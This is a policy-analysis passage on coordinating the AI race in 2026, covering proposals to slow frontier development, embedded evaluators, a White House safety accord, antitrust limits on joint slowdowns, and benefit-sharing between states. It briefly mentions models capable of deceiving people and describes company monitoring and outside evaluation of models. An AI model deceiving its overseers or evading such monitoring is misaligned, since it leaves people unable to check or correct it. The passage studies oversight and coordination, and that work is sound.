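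Opening data centers to inspection reveals some of an honest company's secrets, but it could force a company with a forbidden project to abandon it. Anthropic's founders could make their pledges much more convincing by irrevocably transferring the pledged shares to a charity. Until they do, an insincere founder could make the same pledge without giving anything up. OpenAI has already transferred 26 percent of its shares, so the remaining doubt is whether the people who control them are independent.

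| Device | Who has to enforce it | Weak point after a win |
|---|---|---|
| Charter or profit cap | Directors, courts, attorneys general | The company may rewrite it, and its enforcers may be its own directors |
| Widely held shares | Courts of the host country | The government may seize them, or controlling owners may never pay out |
| Cash deposit | Trustee | It is tiny compared with the prize |
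| Deposit of shares | Trustee and courts | The winner may move everything valuable out of the company |
| Exchange by small steps | Suppliers who can stop delivering | The winner may no longer need them |
| Verification | Rivals who can still respond | Proof of cheating may come too late |
| Shared shutdown keys | Other governments | The host has the machines and may remove the locks |

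## Can rival companies agree to slow down together?

Companies might agree to build more slowly even if they doubt that a winner would share its gains. In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies publicly backed such an agreement, and within a week some of their customers sued them for it. By early December, none of the four had publicly made a binding promise to a rival to slow down.

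### From an essay to an accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei proposed slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without stopping it. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

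His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check that it follows its own safety practices and to report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on how fast they advance. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

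In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, companies might agree that if a model can break into software at a certain success rate, its developer must pass specified safety checks before developing or releasing it further. They might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the idea within hours. They committed to much less. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right".

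OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing down. BusinessToday's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that the three were working on an industry standards body, and that Altman told employees they would have to create it without relying on the government to lead.

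President Trump rejected calls for regulation but announced an AI task force and said he would appoint an AI czar, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). On September 29 he signed a voluntary accord at the White House with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

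Under the accord, each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an independent auditor and has a board committee oversee all this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

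None of the four measures concerns the pace of development. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, every leading developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so a company could sign without changing much. Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

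### What the companies had done by December

Companies made the most progress on embedded evaluators. In October, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR and three other organizations. All four publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

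Evaluators could help most if the race is a stag hunt, in which each company would slow down if it trusted its rivals to do the same. Rivals can be more confident that a company is holding back if an evaluator has seen its training plans than if it only issues a press release. But the commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have fallen short of giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

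Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish a bank. METR can report its results, but it can't fine anyone.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, points out that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and is paying it $1 billion over five years.

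It also isn't clear what the evaluators would measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticizes Amodei for basing a speed limit on SALT, the Cold War arms talks. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data center training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. A speed limit would therefore depend heavily on people inside the companies.

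Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. On November 30 Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead.

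When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all leading developers. If a new generation of models normally takes 120 days and all capabilities research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 percent and a 90-day wait by 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

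Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Rivals therefore have little reason to see the six-week delay as a credible commitment that might lead them to slow down too.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Anthropic released two frontier models in November, the month it went public. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models and said they planned to slow this work, not stop it. Google had presumably trained its models before it could react to Anthropic's delay, so its releases don't prove that one company's restraint has no effect on others.

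### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei had asked the American government to mediate talks between the companies or "at least enable" them. Amodei was worried about antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree on.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, which means they don't ask whether the agreement did any harm. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the damage to it.

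If three carmakers agreed to build fewer cars, prices would rise, and a court would condemn the agreement without considering whether it made the roads safer. Three AI companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly would also give customers less than they would get under competition. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see this as a restriction of output, and that if the court found no other purpose, almost no safety argument would save the agreement.

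The Supreme Court has rejected such arguments before. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Court refused to weigh safety against competition, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. In 1990 the Court ruled illegal a boycott by lawyers who wanted higher pay for defending the poor, even though better pay might have improved the defense.

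The legal risk also depends on how the companies word their agreement. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Joint research is much safer legally, but it leaves every company free to race.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance owe only actual damages, rather than triple, if they lose an antitrust suit. But the act generally doesn't protect agreements that limit members' research outside the joint project, as a pacing agreement would.

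Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a further exception, which lawmakers had reportedly added to the annual defense bill by mid-September. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. As Asianet Newsable describes it, the exception covers sharing information but not agreeing to slow down.

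The customers' lawsuit shows how little it takes to create a legal risk. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on September 18 on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the executives' replies to Amodei and the July letter by AI employees. To win, they would have to prove that the companies agreed to act together, and public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of that. But even a weak case may discourage companies from talking to each other, because successful plaintiffs can usually claim triple damages.

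The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need an exemption. Most opposed one but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all, partly because the engineers' case may forbid it. This expert preferred guidance to a law because guidance is easier to withdraw. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

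OpenAI thinks its current talks don't need a waiver, which is plausible if the companies discuss only safety methods. A promise not to train a particular model is much riskier, and guidance might not protect it. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge their plan, but that wouldn't stop their customers from suing.

A law ordering each company to slow down could avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. American courts also protect companies that lobby together for such a law. In his November essay, Amodei calls for a law that would let regulators block the training or release of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

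### Do the rules protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want safety rules to keep competitors out. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel and that the cost of complying would crush new companies. AI Central argues that if Congress turns the White House accord into law, the signatories will have written rules they already follow, while smaller developers will have to build safety organizations from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also accused the companies of trying to lock out competitors. His agency is one of the two that could issue antitrust guidance, so the companies may wait a long time for it.

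One reply is that the rules could apply only to the largest developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework Anthropic published in June would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

This exempts small startups, but a serious challenger would cross the threshold before reaching the frontier. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take up 5 percent of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.25 percent of a $20 billion one. Developers that let anyone download their models would have a further problem, because Anthropic wants a government agency to be able to withdraw dangerous models, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

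A speed limit, on the other hand, could disadvantage the leaders more than their challengers. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar rule for the whole industry would let companies that are behind catch up. That makes pacing a strange way to protect a lead. A narrower gap could also make the leader less careful, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions when its closest rival is only just behind.

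### When voluntary pledges beat regulation

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of making developers careful. Blanket regulation punishes any developer that skips precautions. Under the voluntary scheme, developers choose whether to pledge to take precautions, and other developers or an institution punish only those that break their pledge.

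In the underlying model of the race, careless developers are faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. Suppose that two careful developers need three years to win a prize of 300 and that carelessness cuts this to two years. If both are careful, each expects 50 a year. If both are careless, each expects 75 a year before accounting for the chance of disaster. Both are therefore better off if they are careless, as long as that chance is below one-third.

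In the model, a developer that is the only careless one always wins, and its expected payoff is 150 a year before allowing for disaster. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, so with these numbers carelessness spreads unless the chance of disaster is above about 78 percent.

| Chance of disaster | Better for both developers | What tends to spread | Effect of blanket punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
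| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness | Slows useful progress |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness | Makes both better off |
| Above 78% | Care | Care | Changes little |

Han and colleagues found that voluntary pledges backed by punishment led to good outcomes in all three ranges of risk. When the risk is low, developers can stay out of the scheme and keep their speed. When it is intermediate, they have a reason to sign. At a 50 percent chance of disaster, for example, each developer expects 50 a year if both are careful and 37.5 if both are careless. A signatory that cheats expects 75, so a penalty of more than 25 a year would make it keep the pledge.

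The argument for letting developers stay out depends on the assumption that a disaster hurts only the careless developer. An AI disaster could instead hurt everyone, in which case a company might gain by refusing to sign even though the world would be better off if it were careful. Amodei makes this point against self-regulation, arguing that a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. Voluntary pledges are better suited to risks that fall mainly on a company and its own customers.

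The White House accord also lacks the penalties that make the scheme work. Without them, a reckless company can sign as easily as a careful one. The companies would have trouble punishing a company that cheats, because jointly refusing to deal with a competitor could violate antitrust law.

### Have earlier safety pledges held?

Since 2023, many AI companies have made if-then commitments, promising that if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, they will have certain safeguards in place or stop. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) conceded that these commitments were often vague and thinly justified, but defended them as first attempts. He argued that nobody understood the risks well enough yet to write good rules, so companies might learn faster by publishing rough ones and revising them. This is a sensible way to develop safety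 practices, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down needs to know that the promise will still hold next year.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a weaker commitment, reasoning that pausing while competitors continued might not make the world safer. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

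A company in a stag hunt can reasonably make its restraint conditional on its rivals'. But if every leading company does this, one reckless release could free them all from their promises at once.

OpenAI has also dropped a promise without such an excuse. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team doing that research.

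Less demanding pledges have been more successful. Zvi writes that the major developers all test their models before release, but he doubts the tests have enough force. He also points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping a separate policy of its own, and he takes this as a sign that a company could meet a legal requirement without changing its behavior.

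Amodei made another promise in November, writing that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop if it came to believe otherwise, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic itself would decide whether it could still build AI safely, and it now has public shareholders who could lose a great deal if it stopped.

### Restraint without sharing

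None of the main pacing proposals of autumn 2026 offered the losers of the race a share of the winner's gains. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies could slow down together without sacrificing their commercial position, which he counted as an advantage. The accord's four measures all concern safety controls.

The closest thing to sharing AI's benefits came in June, when Amodei called for stricter rules for frontier AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic published a plan for dealing with job losses and offered significant funding to support it. The plan could pass some of AI's gains to workers, but it wouldn't make a rival company more willing to come second.

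Sharing the prize could make a pacing agreement easier to keep. In the earlier race for a prize of 100, a company gains 20 by breaking an agreement to be careful, so the penalty must be more than 20 to deter it. If the loser received 20 percent of the prize, a penalty of just over 6 would be enough. But if rivals also agreed to split their profits, they would have even less reason to compete, so a court might find the profit split harder to accept than the slowdown.

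## What could states offer one another?

States can offer things that AI companies can't, such as tax revenue, military protection and permission to buy advanced chips. They can also tie these offers to safety rules for their own developers, who can obey a law without breaking antitrust rules. But some offers could make the race more dangerous by helping a trailing country catch up.

### Resources, access and money

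*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that countries could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds.

Development resources include computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models. Governments could jointly pay for a pool of computers, much as they pay for physics research at CERN, or subsidize cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. One resource is often of little use without the others. For example, a country can't do much with chips if it lacks engineers.

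A country or company can share access by letting people abroad use its systems through an app, connect their own software to them, or download them. Price can be a barrier even if a system is available everywhere. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Streaming services and cloud providers, by contrast, often charge less in poorer countries.

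Proceeds from AI are the easiest benefit for recipients to use, because they can spend the money on whatever they need most. A government could tax AI companies and increase its foreign aid, or a group of governments could buy shares in those companies and pay the dividends to people abroad. The dividends would tend to grow as AI became more profitable, which is also when AI might put the most people out of work.

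Governments have different reasons to share the benefits of AI. Some want to reduce poverty or help poorer countries build their own AI, while others want allies, export markets or compliance with safety rules. A form of sharing that serves one aim may not serve another. Cash can reduce poverty, for example, but may leave a country as dependent on foreign AI as before.

### Benefits and power

Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly as it was. Power-sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver, for example by providing a copy of the most advanced model, offensive military technology, or a veto over how the giver develops and uses its AI. The line is blurry because a very large gift of money that the giver can't take back also gives the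 recipient power.

To share the benefits of AI without sharing power, the United States could offer other states a model one to three generations old, or one that only helps with medicine. It could also limit how fast the model runs, monitor its use and cut off access at any time. If it gave away its latest model for others to run without supervision, it would be sharing power.

Because of the commitment problem, benefits may not be enough to persuade a state such as China to give up its own advanced AI program. Justen therefore thinks the United States should also consider sharing power.

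But giving a rival power in the form of AI technology also helps it catch up. A veto over the leader's most dangerous projects might be safer, because it would constrain the leader without speeding up the rival.

### How sharing can make a race safer or more dangerous

In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e). Sharing the proceeds raises safety by reducing enmity, but sharing capability can lower safety by shrinking the lead.

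Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it shares technology with its rival and this halves the lead to 0.2, its safety level falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 60 percent. Enmity would have to fall to 0.25 to bring the safety level back to 0.8.

Adding payments to the model shows how much money it would take to reduce enmity by a given amount. Suppose the winner gives the loser a fraction t of the prize, and both value the money equally. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to e − 2t, and the winner's prize shrinks from 1 to 1 − t, so effective enmity falls from e to (e − 2t)/(1 − t).

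| What the leader shares | Lead | Effective enmity | Safety | Leader's expected payoff | Trailing state's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Technology that halves the lead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 6.25% of the prize | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| The same technology and one-seventh of the prize | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

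A gift of technology hurts even the state that receives it, because that state still loses the race and the race becomes more dangerous. Sharing 6.25 percent of the prize makes both states better off, because the leader can take full precautions without tempting its rival to overtake it.

The contrast between sharing technology and sharing money is less sharp in practice. Sharing technology can also make losing the race less bad, and safety then rises if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead. Money can shrink the lead if the trailing state receives it during the race and spends it on chips. Paying after the race avoids this problem, but the winner may break its promise to pay. A leader can also share technology without losing ground if it hands over an old discovery only when it makes a new one, as in the bargain Stafford and Trager modeled.

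In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that publishing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could bring AI developers so close together that none could take a time-consuming precaution without falling behind. But it might also prevent a small group from monopolizing AI's benefits. He was more confident in openness about safety methods and goals, and favored letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

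Safety methods are different, as an extension of the race model shows. If the lead is only 0.2 and both states adopt a method that halves the speed they lose by taking precautions, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, the same improvement as halving enmity would bring. States that distrust each other already share some safety information. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives other governments, including China's, tracking data that helps prevent satellite collisions.

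### Chips for Peace

Benefit sharing could be part of a wider agreement. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a group with three commitments. Members would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would cooperate to stop countries outside the group from developing high-risk systems.

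Each commitment supports the others. The benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and because outsiders face limits, members can be confident that nobody will undercut them by ignoring the rules. Recipients could choose among cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, and cash.

O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. O'Keefe proposes instead that member states agree on common standards and write them into their own laws. International experts and other members would check that each had done so. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from advanced chips and models. The threat is serious because the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes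 all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

Expulsion deters rule-breaking only if the expelled country loses its benefits. Suppose the safety rules cost a member 10 a year, and access to American models over the internet is worth 15. The member gains 5 a year by complying and nothing if it is expelled. Suppose instead that the group gave it chips and copies of the models that would still be worth 12 a year after expulsion. It would then do better to break the rules and keep the chips and models. O'Keefe warns about this kind of defection and thinks benefits have to empower recipients without making it profitable to leave.

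But a benefit is less reliable if the provider can withdraw it. Access to AI over the internet gives the recipient a reason to follow the rules, but the recipient has to trust the provider to keep its word. One compromise would be to give a member state a block of company shares for each year it followed the rules. If it later cheated, it would keep the shares it had already earned and lose only future ones.

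The package would bind weaker members more tightly than the United States, which leads the chip supply chain and would be hard to expel from it. The Netherlands and Taiwan could withhold essential parts of that chain, but they rely on American protection or trade. Another difficulty, O'Keefe points out, is that governments may be lenient with companies they see as national champions, and even more lenient with their own AI projects.

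### What the United States and China could trade

China might want American chips more than anything else the United States could offer, but chips would also shrink the American lead the most. Offers that don't speed up Chinese AI development would be safer. Justen suggests sharing specialized AI for defense, such as protection against cyberattacks or biological weapons. In return, China would stop certain high-risk projects and promise not to steal American models. The United States could also invite Chinese scientists to help test its systems.

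A state that fears for its survival may want reassurance more than technology. Patell and Guest describe "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten other countries' survival. They also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that American AI systems follow. China would then need a way to check that the rules were in place and that nobody could remove them.

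Such reassurance would probably have to come from the US government as well as from companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese leaders see American companies this way, they may doubt a company's promise to share the benefits of AI unless the US government supports it.

Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States might obtain Chinese restraint in return for fairly small concessions. But according to Justen, a generous offer could signal that the United States considers AI decisive, which might encourage an arms race. Other states might also speed up their AI programs to have something to give up in a deal.

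### Countries with less to bargain with

Some countries outside the race have things that the leaders need. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, and Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that it could use its market to demand both advanced AI and the means to build its own. The United Arab Emirates is planning a data center campus that would use a gigawatt of power. CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States continue its partnerships with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking it in computing power.

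Most poor countries have much less leverage and little say in the rules. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations report on seven recent international AI agreements and initiatives. The members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none.

Sharing AI's benefits with a country outside the race doesn't directly make the race safer unless the competitors care about the recipients. The same is true of a company's pledge to pay strangers. Including poorer countries could still improve safety, because reckless developers might otherwise move there and a large country would find a widely supported agreement harder to ignore. These arguments are reasonable, but they may justify giving a country only enough to get it to join.

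Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped create it. They compare obstetric forceps with the modern seat belt. A family of London surgeons invented forceps in the 17th century that made difficult births much safer, but kept them secret for more than three generations to protect the family business. When a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt in 1959, the company let other carmakers use the design for free.

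Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments for sharing the benefits of AI and accept that some have limits. An argument from human rights, for example, supports sharing technology with people who lack food or medicine, but loses its force once they have enough. The moral case also gives the winner of an AI race a reason to share, but gives no one a way to make it share.

In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to serve both purposes by combining redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

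### Objections to sharing between states

A promise to share AI's benefits may add little if AI spreads through the market anyway. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2, and the price of using leading models was falling quickly. If states will get most of AI's benefits even without winning the race to develop it, they have less reason to race.

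Being able to buy AI products on the market is a poor substitute for a promise between rival states to share AI's benefits. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China, the country whose fear of losing the AI race matters most to the United States. Governments can also close markets that are now open. Even where a state can buy the winner's products, that does not entitle it to a share of the profits.

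Critics can also argue that sharing is unworkable because governments rarely send large sums abroad. Rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7 percent of their national income in foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, exceeded it. After decades of seeing this target missed, a country has good reason to doubt a much larger promise about AI. An international fund that bought shares in AI companies now would be more reliable because it wouldn't depend on legislators approving new aid every year, but somebody would have to pay for the shares.

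The objection that sharing is dangerous applies mainly to sharing resources and access. Terrorists could misuse a powerful model, and a country that received many chips could become another competitor. Providers can reduce these risks by keeping models on their own computers, where they can monitor users, and by checking whether customers are using cloud computing to train dangerous systems. Sharing proceeds avoids most of these risks, although recipients could use the money to buy chips.

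Finally, powerful states could use sharing to coerce weaker ones. A government might restrict exports it would otherwise have allowed, and then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. Or it might supply AI on generous terms until another country's hospitals and tax offices depended on it, and then threaten to withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues respond that recipients should help design the agreements. That would make the terms fairer, but it wouldn't stop a provider from breaking them. Recipients would be better protected if they had several suppliers or owned assets that nobody could withdraw.

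A provider that can cut off other countries' access to advanced AI can use that power to punish those that break safety rules, but also to coerce those that follow them. An independent body could decide when a breach justified cutting off access, but the United States and China would both have to accept its decisions.

### What governments were offering in late 2026

None of the main government offers in late 2026 bound a country to share AI's gains with others.

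The United States has mostly used technology as a bargaining tool. In 2025 it repealed the AI Diffusion Framework, which had sorted countries into three tiers for receiving chips (Shamir and Khullar, 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended replacing the framework with revised tiers and offering chips in deals with countries that might side with either superpower. Such deals can give a country valuable technology, but they don't entitle it to a share of what America earns from AI.

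America's direct offers have been small. In 2024 a partnership led by the State Department pledged $100 million to help developing countries use AI, or about 14 cents for each of the world's nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. America's export bank approved almost $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. A signed loan can be legally binding, but the borrower must repay it.

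China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative makes "shared benefits" one of its basic principles. According to Dennis and colleagues, it includes support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries and access to AI products. This is closer to an offer to share than anything in the American proposals, but it is a statement of principles and doesn't commit China to pay a particular amount.

At talks on AI in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

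The dialogue covers AI's benefits as well as its risks, so it could become a place to negotiate over sharing those benefits. But the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House had not said when the incident channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose. The two governments were more specific about ordinary trade, agreeing on recommendations to ease tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction.

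The United States did not put chips up for negotiation in its talks with China. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called them "the crown jewels of American technology", according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. In the race model, withholding chips could make the leader safer by protecting its lead. But the United States didn't offer China a share of the proceeds instead, so it did nothing to make losing the race less bad for China.

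The two leaders also describe the problem differently. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "under human control", while Trump emphasized keeping America's lead, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in November Trump rejected global AI regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety. Xi's position makes a safety agreement easier to imagine, but a trailing country has an obvious interest in calling for restraint, and a speech doesn't show what China would give up.

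The United Nations offers a forum for these discussions. Its members agreed in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues suggested countries could use to work out how to share AI's benefits. The dialogue would give poorer countries more of a voice than talks between superpowers do. But Dennis and colleagues warn that UN processes often move too slowly to keep up with AI, and agreeing to a dialogue doesn't oblige anyone to share.

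Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The last aim includes building AI for science and medicine, but the proposal doesn't include a promise to share profits.

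Burnham has, however, offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Sharing this expertise could make a race safer without helping anyone catch up. The institute has a lot to offer, with a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The offer doesn't oblige other countries to follow the institute's advice.

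The compact's form is undecided, and both the United States and China would need to agree to it, according to a Politico report summarized by the Greek news site Enikos. One person familiar with the plans said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. The United States may be hard to persuade, since Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

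## What do earlier bargains to share a technology's benefits show?

Governments have promised to share the benefits of new technologies since the first atomic bombs, and many of these promises are now old enough to judge. Of six prominent cases, two delivered most of what was promised: a fund that helps poorer countries stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and an international satellite consortium. A plan to put nuclear energy under international control never started. A nuclear treaty, a scheme for deep-sea mining and a pool of Covid vaccines had mixed or disappointing results.

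### An offer to give up a monopoly

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, made the offer in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the world's uranium. The authority would also promote peaceful uses and supply countries with material for research and power. In return, every country would renounce the bomb and admit the authority's staff.

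The two sides could not agree on who should go first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, when the Americans would have given up very little and could have taken the results and withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

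Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only afterward set up measures to check compliance. The United States would have disarmed before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Exchanging small steps, as Schelling recommended, would have been difficult because a country can't take back a secret once it has revealed it.

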